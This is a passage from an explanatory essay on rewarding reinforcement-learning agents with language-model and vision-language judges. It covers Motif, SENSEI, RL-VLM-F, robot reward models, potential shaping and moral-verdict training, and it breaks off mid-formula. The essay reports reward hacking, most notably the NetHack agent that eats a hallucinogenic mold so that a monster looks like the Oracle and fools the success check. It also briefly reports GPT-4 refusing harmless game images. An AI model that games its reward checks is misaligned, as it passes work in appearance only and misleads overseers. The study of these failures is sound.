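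The player starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills the agent could have made. Motif's agents killed it in 33.4% of games, with wide variation between runs (± 25 points). The paper presents this as a sign that the reward captures human intuition. However, messages about kicking the kitten were among the worst-rated, so after the cut at the median they earned zero reward rather than a penalty. Much of the improvement may come from removing the score's incentive to kill the pet. The prompt that favoured combat also raised the rating of the message asking the player to confirm an attack on the little dog.

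### The hallucinated oracle

In the hardest task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never left the first level.

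The agent had learned to survive there for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as some other creature, and the monster's appearance keeps changing. The agent then looked for a monster and stood next to it without fighting back, even if the monster attacked. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success gave the reward.

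Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards produce bad behaviour together even though each leads to acceptable behaviour alone. Agents trained only on the task reward never found the trick, and those trained only on Motif's reward had no reason to look for an oracle.

Calling the task reward "acceptable" overstates its quality, because it had a loophole from the start. An agent trained on it alone behaved well only because it was too weak to reach any oracle. Motif's reward made the agent better at surviving, which allowed it to reach the loophole. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar explanation in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They say that Motif led the agent to explore more deeply and so encounter rarer parts of the game. A comment under D'Oro's post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition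 on NetHack* also attributes the trick to reinforcement learning rather than to Llama 2, which only judged messages.

The drive also helped with the intended task. When the team changed the check so that a hallucinating agent could not pass, agents with both rewards still reached the real Oracle, though less often. In another experiment, they kept the faulty check but reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, and the agent went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. The same rewording had made no clear difference to the game score. Nobody could have predicted from reading the two prompts which one would lead the agent to cheat.

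The Eureka experiments tested a whole reward function at a time, but a brain-like AGI would probably have many separate rewards, as people do. The oracle case suggests that developers could test each reward alone, find nothing wrong, and still get a bad result from the sum. D'Oro warns that combinations of rewards meant to align other models could go wrong in the same way, and has no general solution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning on language models, cautions that simply adding an exploration reward to a task reward can distort learning. It cites the use of separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, which has made training more stable in older systems. Separate policies might not have helped in the oracle case, since the exploring policy could discover the yellow mold and the task policy could then learn from that experience.

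### Learning the drive during play

Motif was meant to replace hand-made rewards, but it still depended on one, because its messages came from agents that had already trained for up to a billion steps on the game's score. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that removes this requirement. While the agent plays, a language model on another machine labels the messages the agent encounters, and ONI updates the reward as the labels arrive, without making the agent wait. The agent takes about 30,000 steps a second, and the language model often labels no more than 0.04% of the agent's observations. In a run of two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, it labeled about 810,000 messages.

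Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of reward. The first was a lookup table of messages that the language model had labelled helpful or unhelpful, which gave no reward for unlabelled messages. The second was a small classifier network trained to predict those labels, and the third was a Bradley-Terry model like Motif's. The classifier matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it did somewhat worse. Without any reward from the game, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. The classifier still worked with only 1% of the labels, while the lookup table did much worse.

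*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how agents learn skills, argues that comparisons give finer rewards than direct verdicts, which may recognise success but miss degrees of it. In ONI, however, Zheng and colleagues found no significant gain from comparisons over yes-or-no labels. They suspect this is because their agents see only the early game, where the same few helpful messages recur. They also found no significant difference between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as judges for Motif, so a newer small model seems to have enough knowledge for these tasks.

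An even simpler method, which used no large language model, came close to Motif's performance. It rewarded each message according to how similar its words were to the words of the goal. It failed only when the goals required some understanding. For example, it produced nearly identical agents when the goal was to collect gold without killing monsters and when it was to kill monsters without collecting gold, because both goals mention the same things. ONI produced one agent that collected gold and another that fought monsters. The judgment of a language model therefore adds less in early NetHack than Motif's scores suggest. Some selection among messages is still necessary, since a version that rewarded all messages equally could not compete with Motif in the original study.

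A single reward of this kind also fails when a task has several parts. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent five Motif rewards, one for each of five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. Code written by a language model selects the active skill. The agent reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of attempts, compared with 9% for an agent with one Motif reward for that task. On three tasks that combined several goals, it succeeded in 7% to 25% of attempts, while single-reward agents never succeeded.

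The five skills developed better when the agent practised them all in the same game. It learned basic skills first, which let it reach places where it could practise trading. Agents trained to maximise the game's score rarely used any of these skills, even when they collected many points. Because of similar concerns about the score, the more recent *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses a measure of progress derived from human games as its main metric.

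### SENSEI, and predicting what is interesting

The agents so far have no world model. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gave its agent one, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a brain-like learner. It also replaced text messages with images. GPT-4 chose the more interesting image from each pair, a vaguer criterion than the earlier one of progress in a game. Other systems have a vision-language model score how well an image matches a stated task, but SENSEI's agent explores without a task.

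The images come from an earlier agent that explored by curiosity alone. A reward model learns from GPT-4's choices, as in Motif, after which GPT-4 is no longer needed. The new agent receives the reward model's interest score for each image it observes. Its world model, based on DreamerV3, compresses what it observes into an internal state and learns to predict both how that state will change with each action and the interest score. The agent can therefore estimate how interesting imagined situations would be and use them to improve its policy.

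Rewarding an agent only for interest is not enough to make it complete a task. In one test, the agent had to find a key and use it to open a chest. With only this reward, it fetched the key, went to the chest and stayed there. Standing at the chest with the key counted as interesting and kept earning reward, while opening the chest would have ended the episode. The parked cleaning robot failed in the same way, though its reward was a formula rather than learned from GPT-4.

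SENSEI adds a second reward for situations that the agent cannot yet predict. Eight small networks guess what will happen next, and the reward is higher the more they disagree. The balance between the two rewards depends on the situation. In one test environment, KeyRoom, an ordinary state earns

1 × interest + 0.1 × disagreement

and a state whose predicted interest is in the top tenth earns

0.3 × interest + 1 × disagreement.

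So the agent heads for something interesting, such as a key, and when it gets there, it tries actions whose outcomes it doesn't know. Fixed weights worked less well and were harder to tune.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in small dungeons built from NetHack and on a simulated robot arm at a desk. In the dungeons, the agent picked up keys, opened locked doors and reached the chest more often than Plan2Explore, a leading method that rewards uncertainty alone. It also completed both tasks more often during free play, without being rewarded for it. At the desk, it handled most objects more than the other methods did, while Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm.

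The team then gave agents a task reward in the dungeons and started them from the world models that free play had produced. Those that started from SENSEI's world model learned fastest. In KeyRoom, where the agent must fetch a key to unlock a smaller room, a PPO agent starting from scratch needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task consistently. SENSEI needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many.

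GPT-4's judgments were noisy. The agent handled objects even more often when a hand-written rule about which desk scenes were interesting replaced GPT-4. That rule also helped select the pairs of desk images that GPT-4 compared, so the main experiment involved some human judgment. GPT-4 sometimes refused to process the dungeon images. The team suspects that it mistook a character's horned helmet for satanic imagery, so they redrew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. They also found that the agent tended to reinforce the earlier explorer's habits, because GPT-4 could rate only scenes that the explorer had produced.

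For the desk, the team first told GPT-4 what to find interesting, such as a robot holding an object. They then showed it one image and had it write its own description of what would be worth exploring. The agent did about as well with GPT-4's description as with the team's. A designer would not need to list the interesting things in a new environment, which is an advantage if nobody can foresee them.

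In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), the agent is itself a vision-language model, and its curiosity leads it to test and correct its own beliefs about the world. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) proposes that the main function of drives like curiosity is to build a world model that makes new tasks easy to learn. It recommends judging a drive by the quality of the resulting model, not just by how much of the world the agent has visited. SENSEI does fairly well by that standard in two small dungeons.

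### How far this resembles an innate drive

Motif is laid out much like Byrnes's picture of the brain, with the reward model as the steering subsystem. The reward model is finished before the agent's first game and doesn't change during training. It receives only the text message, while the agent also sees the map and its own health. This narrow input is a little like the brainstem's own crude visual system. The reward also works in dungeons that nobody has seen before, and the agent has to discover how to obtain it.

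Rewarding an opened door resembles what evolution seems to have done with play and curiosity, which are enjoyable long before they are useful. The falling reward for repeated messages is a rough version of getting used to something. SENSEI's world model learns to predict a built-in signal from the agent's internal state, as a Thought Assessor is supposed to do. But that signal depends only on the image and, in the dungeons, on whether the agent has picked up an item. An agent would therefore receive the same reward for picking up a key to help someone as for picking it up to lock them in.

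Motif lacks other features of innate drives. Food is rewarding to an animal when it is hungry, but Motif's reward depends only on the message and on how often it has appeared in the current game. MaestroMotif can switch between drives, but it uses program code to do so rather than anything like a need. Motif also has no counterpart to pain, since the worst messages earn zero. Keeping the negative rewards could fix this, but it would also let in more noise from the judge.

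The lack of social drives would be harder to repair, and it matters most for whether a brain-like AGI would care about people. Nothing in these experiments rewards an agent because another creature is better off. The pet is the nearest thing to a companion, and the agent that mostly spared it would have had some reason to attack it under a different prompt. SENSEI's reward for interest is even further from a moral motive, because people can find cruelty interesting too. Such a drive might help a brain-like AGI explore sensibly and build a good world model early in its learning, but the AGI would still need some other reward to make it care about anyone.

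## Vision-language models score what an agent is seen to do

NetHack prints messages about events such as a door opening, and Motif's judge could work from those messages alone. A household robot gets no such messages, so its judge has to work from camera images. SENSEI used images to find out what was interesting to explore. Most work with vision-language models has a narrower purpose. A person states a task in a sentence, and the model scores how well the agent is doing it.

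### Matching an image to a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tried the simplest version. They used CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, to produce the two lists of numbers in Murphy's textbook version, one for the image and one for the sentence. CLIP learns from pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar lists. For a simulated humanoid, the team wrote a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and rendered an image of the robot at each step. If g is the list for the sentence and s the list for the image, the reward is

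R = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody had to write a formula for kneeling or show the robot an example.

The humanoid learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, succeeding in every test run. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of test runs and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The team suspects that the simulated robot's round feet made balancing on one leg very hard or impossible, and that CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. These rates are somewhat generous. One of the researchers judged all the test runs and counted a run as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. For each task, the team tested only the version with the highest CLIP reward from four training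 runs.

The humanoid always learned to kneel when the largest of the four CLIP models scored it, and never with the three smaller ones. But the models' agreement with human labels on single images improved smoothly with size, so a developer who tracked only that agreement could not have predicted the size at which the humanoid would learn to kneel.

The scene's appearance also affected the success rate. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The movement was the same in each case, but CLIP was trained on photographs and scored the movement less accurately when the scene didn't look like one.

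The team also proposed a correction. An image can match "a humanoid robot kneeling" partly because it contains a robot, which says nothing about kneeling. So they encoded a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", as b. With every list scaled to length 1, and L the line through b and g, the corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

Here proj_L(s) is the point on the line nearest to s, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g) for lists of length 1. With α = 1, we can write the nearest point as b + t(g − b), where t is 0 at the baseline sentence and 1 at the goal. The reward then becomes

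R = 1 − ½(1 − t)² ‖g − b‖²

so only t counts, and the rest of the image drops out. The line may miss something relevant, so intermediate values of α usually worked better than either extreme. The correction improved CLIP's agreement with human labels, mostly for the smaller models, but the humanoid learned its poses without it.

### Asking which image is closer to the goal

Later systems mostly use models that can discuss an image instead of only matching it to a sentence. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave such a model two images from the agent's experience and asked which was closer to the goal. They expected comparisons to be more consistent than scores, which is also why Motif compared messages.

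In their system, the agent acts for a while and stores images of what happened. The judge, usually Google's Gemini Pro, receives random pairs of these images with a one-sentence goal. It first compares the two in writing and then, in a second prompt, picks the better one or neither. A reward model learns from these answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, as in Motif. The system then recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, trains the agent further and collects new images, so the reward improves as the agent reaches new situations.

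Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and carrying a glass of water without spilling. CLIP's reward was good enough only for the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. RL-VLM-F did better than every other automatic method on all seven. On every task except cloth folding, it also did at least as well as the same system using comparisons from the benchmark's own reward function.

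They also had the same judge give each image a score from 0 to 1, which worked less well throughout. On the drawer task, the judge apparently answered 0 so often that the reward model learned to output 0 whatever the robot did. When comparing two images, the judge made most of its mistakes on pairs that showed nearly the same progress. To simplify judging on the drawer task and two others, the team had made the robot transparent, so that only the object was visible.

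In one task, where a robot had to push a cube into a hole, the judge's reward worked better than the human-designed one. The judge's only instruction was to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole. The benchmark's human-designed reward also included points for grasping the cube, which is unnecessary. People add terms like this to help an agent learn, but they can also teach it unwanted behaviour.

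### When no single score will do

RL-VLM-F compares images in pairs but still gives each image one number. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, call this an absolute reward and show that it cannot work in their RingWorld task, where an agent must keep moving clockwise around a loop. Suppose the loop has three places, A, B and C. For every clockwise step to raise the score, B must score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C, which is impossible.

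Their solution adds a relative reward, which scores a change instead of a state. A second network learns from the judge's comparisons to predict which of two images shows more progress. During the agent's training, this network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. The agent receives 1 if both comparisons favour the current image, −1 if both favour the earlier one, and 0 otherwise. The final reward weights the absolute and relative parts equally.

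On six simple tasks, RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L both reached 100% success. They differed in Minecraft, a building and survival game with a much more varied world, where the success rates were as follows:

| Task | Hand-written dense reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 99% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 38% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 58% | 29% | 52% |

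Each figure averages only three training runs, with five test games at each run's best point, and some of the RL-VLM-F results varied widely. But VLM-AR3L did better than RL-VLM-F on all four tasks.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often various judges picked the right image in 100 pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right between 70% and 91% of the time. Several small open models scored 50%, which is chance, on some tasks. CLIP was right on only 7% of the drawer pairs, and agents trained on its reward opened the drawer in 33% of tests on average.

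### Rewards that fall while the robot succeeds

A judge can also fail in a way that its average accuracy doesn't show. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the reward at each moment as a robot arm correctly pressed a button. A good reward should generally rise as the arm approaches the button, but the CLIP-style rewards fluctuated and often fell as it got closer. LIV and FuRL, two methods that adapt CLIP-style models for use as rewards, gave negative scores throughout.

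The team traced part of the problem to the camera viewpoint. When they encoded images of five tasks from three viewpoints, the images grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. This kind of reward follows incidental changes in the image at least as much as it follows the robot's progress.

MARVL fixes this in several steps. It retrains the image encoder on 500 images so that the encoder separates the scene from the viewpoint. It splits each task into stages and uses a projection, much like Rocamonde's correction, to keep only changes that point towards the current stage's goal. It also suppresses low scores, because an agent can otherwise collect small positive rewards without doing anything useful, as the cleaning robot did when it parked beside its charger. On eight simulated tasks, MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than the earlier CLIP-style rewards. It also beat the benchmark's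 hand-written reward at pushing an object and opening a door.

This evidence is mainly about CLIP-style matching. RL-VLM-F instead uses comparisons made by a more capable model. When Wang and colleagues measured its reward over the course of a correct performance, the reward tracked progress better than direct scores did but still had many small dips. A learner that plans only a short way ahead could get stuck at one of them.

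### Judges trained for robots

*Dream2Reward* (2026) describes how the field has since moved from similarity scores and general models to judges trained directly on robot data, and is itself one of these newer designs. The aim is a single judge that works for any robot and any short instruction.

The main obstacle is that robot videos mostly show successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from these videos by pairing them with different instructions or cutting them short before the robot finished. For example, with a different instruction, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Together with real failures from another collection, this gave about 45,000 training examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

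They then tested 22 models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The best, their own RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, GPT-5 by 0.811, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.851 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.906. These general models date from 2025, so their successors may do better. Errors varied widely between robots. RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 points on one two-armed robot, enough to confuse a finished task with a partly finished one.

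Lee and colleagues also used the judges to train a real robot arm. It started with a 5% success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel. Training raised this to 75% with a person's verdicts, 50% with RoboReward 8B's and only 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's. On opening a drawer, success rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45% respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but the order of the judges was the same as on the benchmark.

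Most vision-language judges learn progress from successful videos, with each frame labelled by the fraction of the video that has passed. The halfway frame, for example, counts as 50% progress. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, objected that this doesn't work for failed attempts, in which a robot may get close to the goal and then drop the object. They kept these labels for successes and added comparisons between whole attempts, including failures, because comparisons don't require an exact score. Their training set contained over a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot.

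Their results show that testing a model only on successful videos can be misleading. A version trained only on progress labels gave scores that rose almost perfectly over the course of successful videos, with a correlation of 0.93. But it was much worse at ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, with a rank correlation of only 0.31, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failures raised it to 0.64.

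RoboReward's smaller version scored 0.50 on the same test and its larger version scored 0.47, although the larger one is clearly more accurate on RoboReward's own benchmark. Each team's judge ranks first on that team's test, so we should be careful about treating either test's scores as general accuracy. Even a score of 0.64 means that, ignoring ties, about 18% of pairs are in the wrong order.

Some errors do more harm than others. In a training run on a real robot, RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake. The robot's success rate went from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, and to 85% with Robometer. As a detector of failures, Robometer had an average score of 0.81 out of 1 on seven tasks, but only 0.58 on folding a towel. (The score, called F1, is high only if a detector both finds most failures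 and raises few false alarms.)

*RoboJev* (2026), a more recent open judge, labels each attempt only as a success or a failure. Its developers have not yet used it to train a robot. A test on recorded videos can't show how well it would work in training, because a learning robot makes attempts that are not in the recordings and repeats whatever the judge rewards.

These benchmarks take the goal as given, as Eureka's tests did, and measure only whether the robot did what the sentence described.

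### SIMA 2: the judge also sets the task

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is an agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen, with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learns from recordings of people playing. In an unfamiliar game, a Gemini model then proposes each task as well as estimating a reward for the agent's attempt. DeepMind stores the attempts and their scores and uses them to train the next version of the agent. SIMA 2 improved in this way at tasks it had previously failed, without new human demonstrations.

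DeepMind also ran this loop in worlds that its Genie 3 model generated from prompts. These worlds have no built-in score, so an ordinary reinforcement learner would have nothing to learn from. A successor to language models might need to practise in so many worlds that people could not write a reward for each.

SIMA 2 does not test Byrnes's worry, though, because the agent is built on Gemini and begins with human habits. An agent without those habits might respond quite differently to the same rewards. As with LEARN-Opt's metrics, the same misunderstanding could also affect both the task and its score, if Gemini proposes a bad task and then gives a high score for completing it.

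### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

The judges in this section make many mistakes, and most of the systems turn those mistakes directly into reward. If the task itself has a trustworthy reward R, even one the agent seldom earns, a system can use a judge in a way that lets the judge's mistakes slow the agent's learning but not change which behaviour is best.

The method is called potential-based shaping, and Andrew Ng and colleagues proved its main property in 1999. The judge assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives R plus an extra reward

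F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum, and it works for any number of steps. If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot change this term, because s₀ is the state it started in. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

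Suppose the cleaning robot goes from the kitchen to the hall, then to the doorway, then to its charger. Docking earns 1 and ends the episode. A judge gives the kitchen a potential of 0.2, the hall 0.5 and the doorway 0.8, and the charger has 0 because it is the end. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are:

| Step | R | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hall to doorway | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
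| Doorway to charger | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.20 |

The shaped return is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.61. Without shaping, it would be 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The difference of 0.2 is the kitchen's potential.

The robot now gets positive rewards from its first step, and it can't exploit them. If it parks in the doorway, each further step gives it 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. Parking there forever brings its return down to −0.2, compared with 0.61 for docking. If it goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, it gains 0.25 each time it enters the hall but loses 0.32 each time it leaves.

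Now suppose the judge has the scores backwards and gives the kitchen 0.8 and the doorway 0.2. Going straight to the charger returns 0.01, and staying in the kitchen forever returns −0.8. Docking is better by 0.81, the same margin as with the good judge. But the robot is now penalized for its first two steps, so it will probably take longer to find the charger.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained a reward model on a vision-language model's comparisons of images, much as in RL-VLM-F, but used its output as the potential Φ. They kept Φ below 0.9 so that reaching a goal worth 1 would always bring a positive reward. The guarantee still holds if Φ changes during training, so the reward model could keep learning.

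Because errors do less harm here, the team could use small judges that run on a single processor. On seven simulated tasks, the judges' accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%; always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the judge chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. Agents trained with these judges still learned faster than agents given the task reward alone. Adding the same kind of judgments directly to the task reward, as in RL-VLM-F, interfered with learning in three of the five tasks compared.

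They also replaced the judge with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Labels that were at least 60% correct sped up learning. When every label was wrong, agents did badly at first but still learned to open the door. The guarantee did not ensure this, because it covers the best policy but not whether an agent will find that policy in the time available. In a larger world, an agent with a bad enough judge might never reach the goal.

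### Why this kind of judge cannot supply values

The argument about the robot's return applies from any state, not only from the start. If V(s) is the value of a state without shaping, its value with shaping is V(s) − Φ(s). Φ therefore acts as an initial estimate of the value function, and the agent only has to learn the difference. If Φ equaled V, the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. A language model used this way is a critic in the technical sense, not a reward function.

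This is why shaping is comparatively safe, and it is also why it can't make an agent care about anything new. Suppose a toddler is playing in the hall. The direct route knocks her over and takes three steps, and a careful detour takes four. The judge is horrified by a toddler on the floor and gives that state a potential of −5. The robot that takes the direct route then receives

- 0.9 × (−5) − 0.2 = −4.7 when it knocks her over
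- 0.9 × 0.8 + 5 = 5.72 when it moves on to the doorway
- 0.2 when it docks.

Running the toddler over returns −4.7 + 0.9 × 5.72 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.61, the same as before. The detour returns 0.729 − 0.2 = 0.529, however the judge scores the states along the way. The robot loses 4.7 for hurting the toddler and gets it all back for leaving her behind, so running her over is still the best policy. If docking earned nothing either, every policy would have the same return.

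The method also preserves any fault in R. If Klissarov and colleagues had used Motif's judgments as a potential, the best policy for the oracle task would still have been the one that earned the most reward from the faulty check, and it could still have included eating the yellow mold. A good potential might even have helped the agent find the trick sooner.

To protect the toddler, the designers would have to add the judge's −5 as an ordinary reward, with no refund. The direct route would then return 0.81 − 5 = −4.19, and the robot would take the detour. But the judge's mistakes would then affect the robot's behaviour too. If the judge keeps mistaking dolls for toddlers, the robot will keep going around dolls. If it fails to recognise a toddler under a blanket, there will be no penalty to make the robot stop.

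## Training an agent on a language model's moral verdicts

To protect the toddler in the hall, a designer has to include the judge's disapproval in the robot's reward, so the judge's mistakes affect the reward too. A few researchers have trained agents on such moral verdicts, but only in small simulated worlds. Their judges assessed whether an agent acted rightly, not just whether it completed a task such as opening a drawer or folding a towel.

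### A robot, a piece of fruit and a cat

Hannes Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* reports the simplest of these experiments, which took four weeks on a budget of about $100. In a simulated home of 14 by 12 tiles, a robot has to reach a piece of fruit. A cat sits roughly on the straight line between the robot and the fruit. If the robot moves onto the cat's tile, the cat dies and leaves a bloodstain.

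The first robot learned with PPO and was rewarded only for reaching the fruit. The reward for reaching it at step t was 1 − 0.9t/100, so shorter routes earned more. The robot found the fruit in 99.0% of 10,000 test episodes, and the cat survived in 37.6% of them.

Whittingham then sent the images from those 10,000 episodes to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the prompt, Whittingham described a domestic helper robot, asked what happened in the images and whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, and then asked for a plain yes or no. The prompt did not mention the cat. The 10,000 verdicts cost $20 in total.

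GPT-4o-mini approved of 3,748 of the 3,760 episodes in which the cat lived, and disapproved of 6,052 of the 6,240 in which it died. It approved of the other 188 deaths, or 3.0%, often because it mistook the bloodstain for a spill that the robot was trying to clean up. Sometimes it also confused the order of the images, describing the robot as moving towards a spill when the robot had moved towards a cat and then away from the blood.

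The wording of the prompt strongly affected the verdicts. When an earlier version asked whether the robot's actions "violate" human values, instead of whether they "align" with them, almost every verdict was negative, and Whittingham could not use the verdicts for training. This fault was easy to notice because anyone could see which episodes ought to pass. With a subtler moral question, a prompt that made the judge somewhat too harsh or too lenient might go unnoticed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines the same sensitivity to paraphrase in vision-language models that score robots.

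Training a robot took about a million episodes. Getting a verdict on every episode would have cost about $2,000 at the same price per verdict, and would have taken five to ten weeks if each verdict took three to six seconds and they ran one after another. Whittingham therefore trained a reward model on 8,000 of the verdicts. On the other 2,000, it predicted GPT-4o-mini's answer 97.6% of the time.

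The robot now received the reward for finding the fruit only if the reward model approved of the whole episode. Otherwise it received zero. It also received a small reward if an approved episode ran out of time, so that sparing the cat was rewarded even when the robot didn't find the fruit. After a first round of training, Whittingham raised this small reward from 0.01 to 0.1, slightly reduced the penalty for each step and trained the robot again.

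| Robot | Cat survives | Fruit found | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fruit reward only | 37.6% | 99.0% | 11.5 |
| After the first round with verdicts | 93.6% | 89.9% | 20.7 |
| After the second round with verdicts | 96.9% | 94.1% | 17.2 |

The retrained robot took longer routes and sometimes hesitated, apparently to avoid going near the cat at all.

The experiment shows that a language model can supply a moral consideration its user left out, because nobody had told GPT-4o-mini that the cat mattered. But the robot received only a narrow version of that knowledge. The reward model's input was a simplified map with one layer for the cat, and Whittingham suspects that the model quickly learned to detect when the robot and the cat were on the same tile, which a programmer could have coded in one line.

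Whittingham imagines the robot in a home that also has a dog, and expects the robot to harm it. GPT-4o-mini would presumably label crushing a dog as wrong too, but it played no part in the training after it had labelled the episodes. Whittingham calls this goal misgeneralisation, but it would also be a failure of the reward function, because the reward model has never been given an episode with a dog either and could not correct the robot.

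### Why some cats still died

The final robot killed the cat in 3.1% of episodes. The similarity to the 3.0% of deaths that GPT-4o-mini approved is a coincidence, since one number is a share of episodes and the other a share of deaths. If the judge mistakenly approved deaths at random 3% of the time, the robot would have no incentive to kill the cat, because crushing it on the way to the fruit would earn about 0.03 on average, compared with almost 0.9 for going around.

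The misses could do harm if they were concentrated in situations the robot could find. If GPT-4o-mini always mistook blood near the kitchen table for spilled sauce, the reward model might learn to approve of deaths there, and the robot might learn to cause them. The reward model's accuracy of 97.6% neither rules this out nor suggests it. A simple rule that disapproved whenever the cat died, and approved otherwise, would have matched GPT-4o-mini on 98.0% of the 10,000 episodes, so the reward model could have ignored all of the judge's misses and still scored as well as it did. The reward model also received only the map, not the images, so it could have learned where the judge went wrong but not what the stain looked like.

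Other explanations seem at least as likely. Deaths fell from 6.4% to 3.1% between the two rounds, apparently with the same reward model, so the training may have been unfinished. The reward model had also learned from a robot that headed straight for the fruit, and it might have misjudged the new robot's detours.

The reward also made some risk worthwhile. A dead cat cost the robot the reward for that episode and nothing more. Suppose a route past the cat takes 10 steps and carries a 3% chance of stepping on it, because PPO picks moves partly at random, while a safe route takes 14 steps. With the settings of the second round, and leaving out discounting, the average rewards are

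- 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.892 for the risky route
- 0.888 for the safe route.

The robot does slightly better by taking the risk, even if the judge never makes a mistake. If each death also took 1 point off its score, the risky route would be worth only 0.862, and the robot would do better by going around.

Inexpensive tests could show which explanation is right. Whittingham could run the reward model on the roughly 310 fatal episodes to see whether the robot earned any reward for them. If it did, GPT-4o-mini could judge the same episodes for about 60 cents, which would show whether the errors came from its verdicts or from the reward model. The most informative test would be to train several new robots using the simulator's record of whether the cat died. If about 3% of cats still died, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts would not be the cause.

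### Text games with an artificial conscience

An earlier study, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), included such a control. It used 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every action that helped or harmed someone, with a severity from 1 to 3. Murder counted as 3 and theft as 2. The games' own scores were a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral.

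The team's agent chose among commands proposed by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learned from the game's points which commands to prefer. The conscience was another language model, RoBERTa, which the team had trained on everyday moral judgments. It scored each command rephrased as a short sentence beginning with "I", without any description of the situation.

Their main method leaves the reward unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. The agent picks its actions using

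Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × B(a)

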